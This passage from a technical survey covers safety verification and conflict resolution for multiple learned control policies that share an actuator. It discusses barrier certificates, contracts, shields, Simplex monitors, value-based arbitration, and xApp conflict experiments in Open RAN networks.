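Researchers have started to verify more general combinations. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents a method for verifying several networks that have memory and act in the same uncertain environment. Marzari and colleagues still consider multi-agent verification an open problem, partly because the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

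Under the survey's definition for cooperating agents, a violation occurs only if at least one agent breaks the shared rule through its own decision. Engineers can therefore check the agents separately, but they would miss a conflict in which each command is acceptable and only the combination is unsafe. The survey raises the question of when separate checks are enough.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety for an unlimited time without following the system step by step. It is a function W of the state that meets three conditions:

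- W is at least 0 in every starting state.
- W is below 0 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever W equals 0, the system's motion makes it increase.

The system can then never reach an unsafe state from a starting state, because it would have to cross the boundary where W is 0.

In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to propose certificates and, where necessary, controllers. In one example with two state variables, the model proposed a controller and the function W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 and negative outside it. The system starts within 0.6 of the circle's centre, and all the unsafe states are more than 1.8 from it, so the first two conditions hold.

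An automatic solver could not check the third condition within 30 seconds. The language model then wrote a proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean accepted the model's third attempt, which shows that W increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. The method produced verified certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark problems, and 22 of these needed Lean because solvers could not finish the check alone. However, the controller in the example is a short formula, which is much easier to reason about than a neural network.

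Engineers do not have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because Lean checks human and AI-written proofs in the same way (*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026). But Doll and Shames (2026) warn in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* that Lean does not check whether the definitions are right. A correct proof that uses the wrong equations of motion would provide little evidence about how the real car behaves.

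A similar argument works for the lane example. The range from 0 to 0.5 metres includes every starting position. If the car is between 0 and 0.2, the arbiter uses B's command and the car moves to between 0.4 and 0.5. If it is between 0.2 and 0.5, the arbiter uses A's command and the car moves to between 0.1 and 0.25. The car therefore never leaves the range.

If the limit were 0.8 metres, engineers would not need to know the arbiter's threshold. If the car starts anywhere between 0 and 0.8, A moves it to between 0 and 0.4, and B moves it to between 0.4 and 0.8. Each network keeps the car within the range, so any arbiter that applies one network's command at each step also keeps it there. An arbiter that adds their commands would need a separate check.

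The difficulty is finding a suitable certificate and checking it when the controller is a large network. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 problems of this kind, in which the certificate was itself a neural network, but the systems had only two to six state variables. Marzari and colleagues conclude that using certificates shifts the burden of verification without removing it.

### Contracts for separate policies

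The shared range in the last example works as a contract, because each network can rely on the other to keep the car inside that range. More generally, an assume-guarantee contract states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee in return. Engineers can then check each network separately and use the contracts to work out whether the combination is safe.

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) uses contracts to train teams of agents. In one task, a knight, a king and a rook move through a maze and press plates to open gates for each other. Each contract covers one part of the task, such as pressing a certain plate, and sets a time limit and a required probability of success. Klukas and Neary trained and tested each policy against its own contract. The teams succeeded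 in every final test on three benchmarks, and comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train.

The contracts in this method assume that an idle agent does not interfere with the others. In the maze, for example, two pieces can occupy the same square. The assumption is reasonable for controllers that take turns with an actuator, if the idle one sends no commands, but it does not cover two policies that command the same brake at once.

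Contracts can also depend on each other. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent may assume that all the others meet their obligations while it meets its own. This apparently circular reasoning is valid if each agent meets its obligation at the next step whenever the others have met theirs so far, because then no agent can be the first to fail.

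For controllers that influence each other through the physical system, a contract may need only one main number per component, its gain, which limits how much the component can amplify a disturbance. According to the small-gain theorem, which Doll and Shames proved in Lean, a loop of two components is stable if the product of their gains is less than 1.

For example, gains of 0.5 and 1.5 have a product of 0.75. A disturbance of size 1 shrinks to at most 0.75 after one trip round the loop and 0.56 after two, and the sum of the original disturbance and what remains after each trip is at most 4. With gains of 0.8 and 1.5, the product is 1.2 and the theorem doesn't guarantee stability, although the system may still be stable. Engineers would need to prove an upper bound on the gain of each learned policy, and a cautious bound could easily be too high to be useful.

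### Simpler substitutes

Engineers can also replace a network with a simpler model and prove how closely the two agree. One VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark pairs a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway with a set of linear formulas that approximate it, each for a different range of states. Verification tools have to show that the network's output stays within a fixed margin of the formulas. If it does, engineers can analyse the formulas instead and add the margin to every result.

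Suppose engineers build a simpler substitute for each of two braking policies and prove that each policy's request is always within 5 of its substitute's. If model checking shows that the substitutes' requests never differ by more than 20, the real requests never differ by more than 20 + 5 + 5 = 30. This just meets the limit in the car study. A supplier could publish such a substitute and its margin while keeping the network secret.

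*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) uses a neural network as a substitute for a controller that must solve an optimisation problem to choose each command. Small differences between the two controllers' commands can add up over many steps to a large difference in position, so the paper calculates how far apart the two systems can drift and enlarges the reachable set by that distance.

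The margin matters more when the arbiter uses a threshold. If a policy's request is just above the threshold and its substitute's is just below, the arbiter may select different controllers in the two systems. The analysis must then follow both possibilities.

### Statistical bounds

When none of these proofs is feasible, engineers can run the complete system many times and count the failures. This works for any number of networks and any arbiter, without inspecting their internals. If n independent runs produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the probability of failure per run, with 95% confidence, under the tested conditions.

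Suppose the system fails in a fraction *p* of runs. The probability of seeing no failure in *N* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*. After 300 runs without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000, the bound is 0.1%. To show that fewer than one run in a million fails, they would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

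Twenty policies form 190 pairs, so testing each pair 3,000 times would take 570,000 runs, and some unsafe pairs would probably still pass. If every pair had a 0.1% chance of failure per run, about 9 or 10 of the 190 would complete all 3,000 runs without a failure.

The runs must also be independent. Three thousand consecutive moments of one drive do not count as 3,000 runs, because each depends on the one before. If a supplier retrains one of the policies, the count starts again.

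Most importantly, the bound applies only to situations sampled the same way as the tests. Tatari's steering policy, for example, failed only from a combination of starting values that was very rare in training. If the test runs had started from typical training positions, the policy might have completed many of them without failing. The rule of three would then have put a small upper bound on the failure rate, but that bound would not have applied to the rare combination.

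## How should an actuator be shared between learned policies?

Fixed priorities and rules for each variable require someone to decide in advance which request should take precedence. Engineers can instead install a guard that blocks dangerous commands, have the arbiter compare the policies' predicted rewards, or train the policies together. A guard prevents accidents but does not settle ordinary conflicts, so engineers can combine it with either of the other methods.

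### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks any command that could make an unsafe state unavoidable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues calculate a shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of how the system responds to commands. Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in per second when the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after each change.

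The calculation works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. List every combination of water level, valve position and time before the valve may move again.
2. Remove the combinations in which the tank is full or empty.
3. Remove any combination in which every permitted command might lead to one already removed.
4. Repeat step 3 until there is nothing more to remove.
5. In each remaining combination, allow only the commands that are certain to lead to another remaining one.

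Suppose the tank holds 98 litres and the valve must stay open for another second. Two litres may flow in and none out, which would fill the tank, so step 3 removes this combination. The next round removes the combination of 96 litres and two more seconds open. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to that combination a second later, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. It also blocks closing below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again.

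The shield needs no information about how a policy chooses its commands, so it works for a neural network of any size and stays valid when a supplier retrains the network. The model can also leave out anything that doesn't affect the safety rule, such as the heater's energy use. But the guarantee holds only if the rest of the model is accurate. If 3 litres per second can flow in and the model assumes less, the tank may overflow despite the shield.

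A shield can give the policy a list of safe commands to choose from, or replace an unsafe command after the policy has chosen it. Replacement is easier with a supplier's finished policy because it doesn't require changing the policy. If the policy ranks several commands, the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one.

When a command has random effects, a shield can limit the probability of an accident instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in a small simulated world where an agent may slip into lava, with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. The shielded agents had few accidents and earned high rewards early in training. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it had accidents throughout training.

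### Shields for several policies

One shield is enough if it can check the final command after the arbiter has chosen or combined the requests. Giving each policy its own shield is harder. Suppose two xApps can each raise a mast's transmission power by 1 dB, the arbiter adds their requests, and the limit leaves room for only 1 dB. If each shield checks only its own xApp's request, the shields can allow both increases, and the combined command will exceed the limit.

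| | B makes no change | B raises power |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no change | Safe | Safe |
| A raises power | Safe | Unsafe |

If each shield assumes that the other xApp makes no change, the shields approve both increases and the power exceeds the limit. If each shield instead guards against every change the other xApp could make, they block both increases and the power can never rise. A single shield that checks the two requests together can permit all three safe combinations, which are no increase and either increase alone.

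*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a problem with this structure to show why separate shields need contracts. If a contract forbids B from raising the power, A's shield can safely let A raise it.

The researchers tested contracts in six simulated environments. In one, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. The safety rule requires that the runner always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without contracts, the runner's shield had to assume that the others might step off their plates at any moment, so it kept the runner out of the doorways. A contract that requires the other two to stay on their plates allows the shield to let the runner through.

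In three of the six environments, including this one, separate shields could not enforce the chosen rule without contracts. In the others, contracts brought the agents' rewards closer to those of a shielded team under central control. To find suitable contracts in the largest environments, the program considered up to 12,001 candidates and certified up to 390 as safe. The program also needed a finite model of the whole system, which may be hard to build when suppliers keep details secret.

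Shields can also work when each agent observes only part of its surroundings. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the better of two shields prevented all collisions while the agents still reached many of their targets.

### Simplex

The Simplex architecture switches control to a simpler, trusted controller when the learned one might endanger the system. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. Engineers originally used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

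When several learned policies share an actuator, engineers can treat the policies and their arbiter as one high-performance controller. The monitor then doesn't need to identify which policies conflict. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that the trusted controller doesn't have to do everything the learned policies do. In a car, it might only stop the vehicle.

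The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the trusted controller brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch at least 40 metres from the obstacle. If engineers can prove only that the controller brakes at 4 m/s² or more, the monitor has to switch at 50 metres, which takes control from the learned policies 10 metres earlier than necessary.

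A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it is certain to recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculate many such regions in advance for different conditions. At run time, the monitor combines the regions that fit the current situation and can also choose between several trusted controllers.

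They tested the design on a real robot that followed a path under a policy trained by imitation. The monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than 10% of the time between commands. The search for weakened requirements in the earlier drone study took about 10,000 times as long on average, though it had a harder task. Only one learned policy controlled the robot, so the experiment shows that the monitor is fast enough but doesn't show how well it handles conflicts.

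Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex to two alternatives. A safety filter that makes the smallest possible correction can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region, which wears out the actuator. Gradually blending the learned and trusted controllers' commands avoids sudden jumps, but opposing commands may cancel out.

The main drawback of Simplex is that none of the learned policies can perform its task while the trusted controller is in control. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions a variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the learned one to avoid unnecessary switches.

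Guards also miss conflicts that pose no immediate danger. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most runtime assurance checks for dangers such as collisions but not for whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. Two policies could send only safe commands and still use up the battery before the vehicle arrives. Belter and Głąbowski found no unified method for assuring several control loops in a mobile network when the loops depend on the same changing network state.

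### Choosing by learned values

An arbiter can use the policies' learned Q-values to resolve conflicts that no guard would detect. These values usually give less weight to later rewards.

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), each policy reports a value for every command. An arbiter adds up the values and chooses the command with the highest total.

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, instead has the policies compete for control. The policy that would lose the most by being overruled decides. If policy *i* prefers command *a*ᵢ and another policy prefers *a*ₖ, the loss is:

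Wᵢ = Qᵢ(*a*ᵢ) − Qᵢ(*a*ₖ)

Suppose a throughput policy and an energy policy share control of a mast's transmission power, and the operator has given the throughput policy priority. With invented values, the methods choose three different commands:

| Power | Throughput policy's value | Energy policy's value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Medium | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Low | 4 | 9 | 13 |

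- Fixed priority chooses high power, which has the highest value for the throughput policy.
- Q-decomposition chooses medium power, which has the highest sum.
- W-learning chooses low power. The energy policy would lose 9 − 0 = 9 if the power were high, while the throughput policy would lose only 10 − 4 = 6 if it were low.

Medium power is a good compromise, but it is neither policy's first choice, so an arbiter that receives only their first choices cannot find it. W-learning also misses it, but needs less information. In the original version, each policy observes what happens when another policy is in control and learns how much it loses, so the policies don't need to interpret one another's commands.

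*Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) compares several methods on a simulated house robot that has to clean, put out fires, watch strangers and recharge itself.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learned policy for everything | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with a strict order of goals | 8.6 |
| W-learning with losses learned from experience | 13.4 |
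| The policy with the highest single value decides | 15.3 |
| W-learning with losses calculated from the formula | 18.2 |

The comparison favours the last three methods, because Humphrys searched for the reward sizes that gave each of them the best overall score. The single policy was also a small neural network by today's standards. Later researchers combined W-learning with deep neural networks, and *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) uses this combination to balance a software system's response time against its configuration costs.

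### Rewards on different scales

Values from different suppliers may not be comparable. If a supplier multiplies all of the throughput policy's rewards by 10, the policy behaves as before when it runs alone, but its values in the table become 100, 80 and 40. High power now has the highest sum, so Q-decomposition chooses it. The throughput policy's possible loss rises to 60, so W-learning also chooses high power.

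Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this problem with a simulated rabbit that must find food and avoid a wolf. When they multiplied the rewards for avoiding the wolf by 10, an arbiter that added up the values performed worse. The same change did not reduce the performance of a second arbiter, which learned to choose which policy to follow using a separate reward for the rabbit's overall success.

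This solution requires somebody to write the overall reward. In the experiment, the arbiter received 1 point when the rabbit found food, 0.5 for any other step on which the rabbit avoided the wolf, and 0 when the wolf caught it. Because this arbiter can only choose between the policies' preferred commands, it could not select medium power in the example above.

Simpkins and Isbell cite a proof, related to Arrow's theorem about voting, that no rule for combining the policies' preferences can meet five requirements at once when there are at least three commands to choose from. The rule must handle every set of policies, follow unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives, be unaffected by the scale of the rewards and prevent any one policy from always deciding. Fixed priority fails the last requirement, and summing the policies' values fails the one about scale.

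In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) have the policies bid for control every few steps. The highest bidder issues the commands until the next auction. In one version, the winner receives a penalty proportional to its bid, which discourages policies from exaggerating their bids. Under certain assumptions, the policy that would gain the most from control wins if its advantage over the others is large enough.

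In tests on two Atari games and a simulated robot that brings food to cats, the auction earned much more reward than a single policy. When a new cat needs food, engineers can add another copy of the same bidding policy. This works well for similar goals with rewards on the same scale. If the policies come from separate suppliers, one trained on rewards ten times as large would be less affected by the penalty and could bid more.

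### Why the values can be too high

Even when the values are on a common scale, they can lead the arbiter to choose a poor command. Q-learning, the usual learning method, calculates a command's value by assuming that the same policy will choose every later command, but when policies share an actuator, other policies choose some of those commands.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show how a system can get stuck as a result. Suppose a robot stands between two parcels. One policy earns 1 point if the robot picks up the left parcel, and the other earns 1 point if it picks up the right one. The task ends when the robot picks up either. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

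| Command | Left policy's value | Right policy's value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each policy's value for waiting is correct only if the robot fetches that policy's parcel at the next step. The robot can fetch only one parcel, so the two values cannot both be correct. Waiting has the highest summed value, so the arbiter chooses it. The values are the same at the next step, so the robot waits forever and receives no reward. Breaking ties at random would not help, because the summed value of waiting is strictly higher than that of any other command.

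In general, adding up each policy's highest value gives at least as much as the highest sum for any single command:

Σ max Qᵢ(*a*) ≥ max Σ Qᵢ(*a*)

At the next step in the example, the left side is 1 + 1 = 2 and the right side is 1. The two sides are equal only when one command is best for every policy.

One remedy is to give later rewards much less weight. Laroche and colleagues prove that the robot cannot get stuck in this way if each step of delay multiplies a reward by at most 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of commands. The proof covers tasks in which the robot can undo every move and no reward is negative. With four commands the factor is at most 1/3, so a reward three steps away counts for less than 4% of its full value, and distant goals would have little effect on what the robot does.

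A better remedy is for each policy to learn the value of what the arbiter will actually do. If the arbiter is going to send the robot left at the next step, waiting is worth 0.9 to the left policy and nothing to the right policy. The sum of 0.9 is less than the value of 1 for setting off at once, so the robot doesn't wait. The learning method Sarsa works this way. Russell and Zimdars showed that it leads to the best overall behaviour, whereas separate Q-learning does not. Laroche and colleagues proved that when policies learn this way, their summed values change exactly as those of a single Q-learner would, provided that every policy observes the full state.

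W-learning has a related weakness. It can underestimate the harm to a policy that the others overrule many times in a row, because its formula measures only the loss from being overruled once and then regaining control.

Sarsa solves the problem only for a particular arbiter and set of policies. If a supplier changes one policy, the others' values may become outdated. Suppliers therefore cannot finish training their policies separately, which removes much of the advantage of having separate policies.

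### Training the policies together

Joint training can find combinations of commands that separately trained policies would miss, such as the best combination in Zhao and Li's two-agent example. The policies can also adapt to one another's effects, as the drone policy did when it trained with its safety filter.

Engineers could also replace all the policies with one. A single policy can in principle learn any behaviour that several policies and an arbiter could produce together, but it may be harder to train because it has to deal with more states. On the 5 × 5 grid that Simpkins and Isbell used, the rabbit, food and wolf can be in 25³ = 15,625 combinations of positions. A policy concerned only with the food or only with the wolf has to deal with 25² = 625.

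Experiments do not consistently favour using a single policy. It scored lowest in the house robot study, and the auction beat it in 2026. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) trained separate policies together by adding up their values. In a series of two-player games, this worked much better than either a single central policy or independent training. The contract shielding study, however, used a centrally controlled, shielded team as its upper benchmark for reward.

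Joint training is difficult to organise when the policies come from competing suppliers. The suppliers would have to share their networks or let the operator train them, and agree on how much weight to give each goal. An update to one policy could also require retraining and retesting the others. If ten suppliers each released four updates a year, the operator might have to do this 40 times a year.

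Engineers also can't see conflicts within a single policy, because there are no separate requests to compare. With the auction, they can see which policy controls the actuator at any moment.

The goals still conflict, but the reward function now resolves the conflict. Humphrys once wrote a combined reward for the house robot under which the best strategy was to jump in and out of the charging plug non-stop. Developers could see the strange behaviour in a log of the robot's commands, but not which part of the reward caused it. They can recover some of this information by training the network to predict the reward for each goal separately. A shield or Simplex monitor can still guard the single policy, but would react only if the behaviour became dangerous.

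## What do experiments in mobile networks show?

Open RAN recreates the conditions that made feature interactions hard to manage in telephony. Competing suppliers provide xApps for the same network, and some xApps are learned policies. Conflicts between xApps are easier to study than conflicts in a car, because most settings are numbers and a bad command usually slows phone connections instead of injuring people.

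The O-RAN specifications require suppliers to train and validate a learned xApp offline before it enters an operator's catalogue. Cinemre and colleagues point out that operators cannot modify the xApp after that, and that it is hard to predict which xApps will run at the same time. In live use, an xApp may therefore run alongside another that its developers never tested it with.

### Where detection happens

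Engineers can look for conflicts at three points. Before deployment, they can compare xApps in the operator's management system. During operation, a conflict mitigation function can read each command on its way from the xApps to the base station, much as a telephone feature manager intercepted messages. Engineers can also watch the KPIs for signs of conflict.

Detectors that read commands can count conflicts that never happen, because the network may reject a command. In the five-phone experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the base station rejected 11 of 207 commands for individual phones because the phones had reconnected under new identifiers, but the detector still counted the conflicts those commands would have caused.

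Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, report a more serious problem with OpenAirInterface, a widely used open-source network program. Its standard version returned random numbers as measurements. It also acknowledged commands to divide capacity between slices without carrying them out, so an experiment that relied on those acknowledgements would not have measured the effects of the commands.

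### Profiling xApps before deployment

Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, describe a system that records how each xApp behaves alone and then estimates how badly two of them would conflict. It resembles the recorded signatures of telephone features, but uses statistics from thousands of measurements instead of a single recording. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the list of settings that each xApp controls from its supplier.
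2. Run each xApp in a test network under various conditions, such as light and heavy traffic, and record its commands and the resulting KPIs.
3. For each pair of xApps, find the settings and KPIs that both affect, and compare the recorded values.
4. Block or remove xApps if the estimated conflict exceeds the operator's limit.

For the third step, PACIFISTA uses cumulative distributions, which show how often a value is at or below each level. Suppose an energy-saving xApp assigns at most 10 resource blocks (units of radio capacity) 90% of the time, and a throughput xApp does so 5% of the time. The gap between the two distributions at 10 blocks is 0.85. The largest gap at any level is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) distance, which ranges from 0 to 1.

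This distance detects differences well but is a poor measure of their size. If one xApp always requests 10 blocks and another always requests 12, the distance between them is 1, the same as if they always requested 5 and 45. PACIFISTA therefore measures severity by the area between the two curves.

Neither measure accounts for when the xApps make their requests. If two xApps each request 10 blocks half the time and 40 the other half, their distributions are identical and both measures are 0, even if the xApps conflict constantly because one always requests 10 when the other requests 40. Using separate profiles for each traffic condition reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

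The researchers ran most of their tests on Colosseum, an emulator that runs real network software over emulated radio links. In one example, a throughput xApp running alone achieved about 4 Mbit/s, and an energy-saving xApp running alone used about 5 of the 50 available blocks. When they ran together, the block allocation swung back and forth. Throughput was about half what the throughput xApp had achieved alone, and the network used more blocks than the energy-saving xApp had used alone, so neither xApp achieved its goal.

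Users lost 16% of their throughput even when the xApps had similar goals, and conflicting goals reduced performance by up to 30%. The profiles record only behaviour, so the method treats learned and hand-written xApps alike.

Engineers can miss a conflict if they don't test the conditions that cause it. Wadud and colleagues note that installing several xApps does not guarantee that a conflict will appear, and that building a simulation with every type of conflict is extremely difficult. *ZODIAC* uses offline data to infer conditions in which xApps would conflict, which engineers can then reproduce in a simulator or test network.

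### Predicting the effect of a conflict

A severity score does not show what users will experience. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, try to predict this from the same profiles. Their method assumes that the latest command always takes effect, so an xApp that sends commands more often has more influence. If xApp *i* sends a command every τᵢ seconds, its weight is:

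wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σ(1/τⱼ)

If the energy-saving xApp acts every 2 seconds and the throughput xApp every 10, their shares of all actions are 0.5/0.6 = 5/6 and 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. The predicted distribution of any setting or KPI is the average of the two separate distributions, weighted by these shares.

If both xApps act once a second but one acts just after the other, the earlier command has hardly any effect. The weights should then reflect how long each command stays in force.

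The researchers tested this on Colosseum with two rule-based xApps that each added or removed three resource blocks at a time. The table gives the K–S distance between prediction and measurement, so lower is better.

| Energy xApp acts every | Throughput xApp acts every | Error for resource blocks | Error for throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 second | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.45 | 0.17 |
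| 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The throughput predictions look good, but this was a fairly easy test. When the xApps ran separately, their throughput distributions were only 0.34 apart, so a mixture of the two could not be far wrong. Their block allocations were 0.99 apart, and those predictions were much less accurate.

The method predicts that the allocation will alternate between the two xApps' preferred levels. In practice, an xApp that changes the allocation by three blocks at a time may never reach its preferred level, because the other keeps moving the allocation back. Brach del Prever and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may be less accurate when xApps react strongly to each other. Learned policies could have the same problem.

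### Trials with real phones

*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory test of conflict resolution with a real radio and three phones. Two rule-based xApps divided the resource blocks between a priority slice and an ordinary slice every 10 seconds. One always gave each slice half, while the other gave the priority slice the average of one half and its share of the phones.

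At first, each slice had one phone, and both xApps assigned each slice half of the blocks. After a minute, a second phone joined the priority slice, giving it two-thirds of the phones. One xApp then assigned that slice (2/3 + 1/2)/2 ≈ 58% of the blocks, while the other still assigned it 50%.

A conflict mitigation function in the controller that hosts the xApps checked whether both had sent commands for the same slice. If so, it rejected the command from the xApp biased toward an equal split. The researchers ran the experiment ten times with this rule and ten times without it.

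| | Without mitigation | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Average download speed | 14.2 Mbit/s | 15.1 Mbit/s |
| Average variation (standard deviation) | 2.96 Mbit/s | 0.65 Mbit/s |

The rule reduced the variation by 78%. The small rise in average speed may be due to chance, because the averages of individual runs with mitigation ranged from 10.7 to 17.6 Mbit/s.

The trial shows that a fixed priority can work over a real radio link, but the conflict was easy to resolve. Rejecting every conflicting command from one xApp has almost the same effect as switching that xApp off, so one would expect the network to be steadier. Without mitigation, one phone's speed repeatedly more than doubled and fell again, which is surprising because the two allocations differed by only about 8% of the blocks. The way the base station applied each change may have contributed to these swings.

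Sinha and colleagues found that real traffic is much less regular than simulated traffic. The load on each slice changed smoothly in their simulation but jumped by tens of percentage points between control cycles with real phones, although the xApps used the same rules. A policy or detector that works well in simulation may therefore react too often in a real network.

### AURA: a latency agent and an energy agent

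Hashemi Natanzi and Tang studied a conflict in which each controller reacts to the other's effects. They built an arbiter called AURA and tested it with two agents that act every five seconds. A latency agent tries to keep the delay in one slice below 18 milliseconds, and an energy agent tries to avoid unused capacity.

The cell has 51 resource blocks. Each slice has a quota, which is the most blocks it may use, and a cap limits the total. The latency agent controls the quotas and the energy agent controls the cap. At the start, the protected slice has a quota of 22, the other slice has 18 and the cap is 48. The agents can then get into a loop:

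1. Traffic increases, and the delay in the protected slice exceeds 18 milliseconds.
2. The latency agent raises that slice's quota by 2 blocks.
3. The extra quota creates spare capacity. If less than 72% of the cap is in use, the energy agent lowers the cap by 2 blocks.
4. If the quotas add up to more than the cap, the base station scales both down. The delay rises again, and the latency agent requests more blocks.

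The scaling also takes capacity from the other slice, even though no one lowered its quota. If the quotas are 30 and 18 blocks and the cap falls to 44, the base station multiplies both quotas by 44/48, so the slices get 27.5 and 16.5 blocks.

#### Why the delay matters

An agent receives the result of a command only after about seven seconds, which includes five seconds between decisions, about a second for measurement and about a quarter of a second to apply the command. It may therefore act again before it receives the result of its previous command. If one step of 2 blocks would have been enough, it may take two and overshoot.

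The researchers argue that the agents will keep oscillating if the product of their gains is above 1, because each trip round the loop then enlarges a disturbance. Under these conditions, the size of the swings should be at least:

step size × ⌈loop delay / time between actions⌉

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up". With the values in the experiment, this is 2 × ⌈7/5⌉ = 4 blocks.

#### The arbiter's three checks

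With AURA, the agents submit proposals instead of changing the settings directly. The arbiter accepts a proposal only if it passes three checks:

- **Feasible state.** After the change, the quotas must add up to no more than the cap, the cap must be no more than 51, and the protected slice must keep a minimum quota.
- **Waiting time.** Nobody may have changed the same setting in the last eight seconds. This is longer than the loop delay, so the agents can see the effect of the previous change first.
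- **Minimum change.** The change must be at least 1 block, which prevents constant tiny adjustments.

If proposals conflict, the arbiter prioritizes restoring the latency target, then throughput, then energy. When it rejects a proposal, it reports to the agent which check failed. It needs no information about how agents make decisions.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also sketch a proof that the system settles. The waiting time ensures that each change takes the previous one into account. If every accepted change improves the most important unmet goal without harming a more important one, the agents must eventually run out of improvements, because there are only finitely many combinations of quotas and caps.

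#### Results

The researchers ran each of four set-ups five times for six minutes, with two periods of heavier traffic. They used real network software and a simulated radio link. In the table, a swing is the range over which a setting moved after the first 40 seconds.

| | No agents | Latency agent only | Both agents | Both agents with AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing in the cap | 0 blocks | 0 blocks | 8.4 blocks | 0.4 blocks |
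| Swing in the protected slice's quota | 0 blocks | 19.0 blocks | 10.4 blocks | 1.4 blocks |
| Protected slice too slow to respond | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Other slice below 8 Mbit/s | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

AURA almost eliminated the swings and kept the other slice from running short of capacity. But the protected slice missed its latency target more often with AURA than in any other set-up. All the latency figures are poor, partly because the simulated radio had long and irregular delays.

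The settled state helps explain this. In a typical case, the quotas were 26 and 18 and the cap was 44. Because the quotas added up to the cap, the latency agent could not get more blocks and the energy agent could not lower the cap. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest letting an agent propose a higher quota and a higher cap together, which the current arbiter does not allow. But the shortage of blocks was only part of the problem. With the same quotas and cap but no agents, the protected slice missed its target 87.0% of the time, and the reason for the remaining difference is unclear.

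#### Did the agents cause the problem together?

The researchers conclude that the agents behave well separately and become unstable together, but the experiment does not fully support this because they never ran the energy agent alone. That agent might have moved the cap just as much in response to the changing traffic. The cap stayed steady when the latency agent ran alone because that agent cannot change it.

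When the latency agent ran alone, it left the other slice short of capacity 55.0% of the time, more than the 40.2% with both agents. AURA's improvement on this measure therefore comes largely from restraining one agent rather than from resolving a conflict between two.

The evidence for a lasting oscillation is also limited. During the second period of heavier traffic and the recovery after it, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs, so only one run reached the predicted minimum movement of 4 blocks. The researchers did not measure the gains, so the condition for oscillation may not have held.

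The waiting time, which is central to the stability argument, had little visible effect. Of 548 rejected proposals, 537 failed the feasibility check and 11 failed the waiting-time check. None could fail the minimum-change check because the agents always moved by 2 blocks.

The network with no agents performed better than AURA for the protected slice and about as well for the other. AURA's lower cap might save energy, but the researchers did not measure energy use.

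#### Would AURA work with learned agents?

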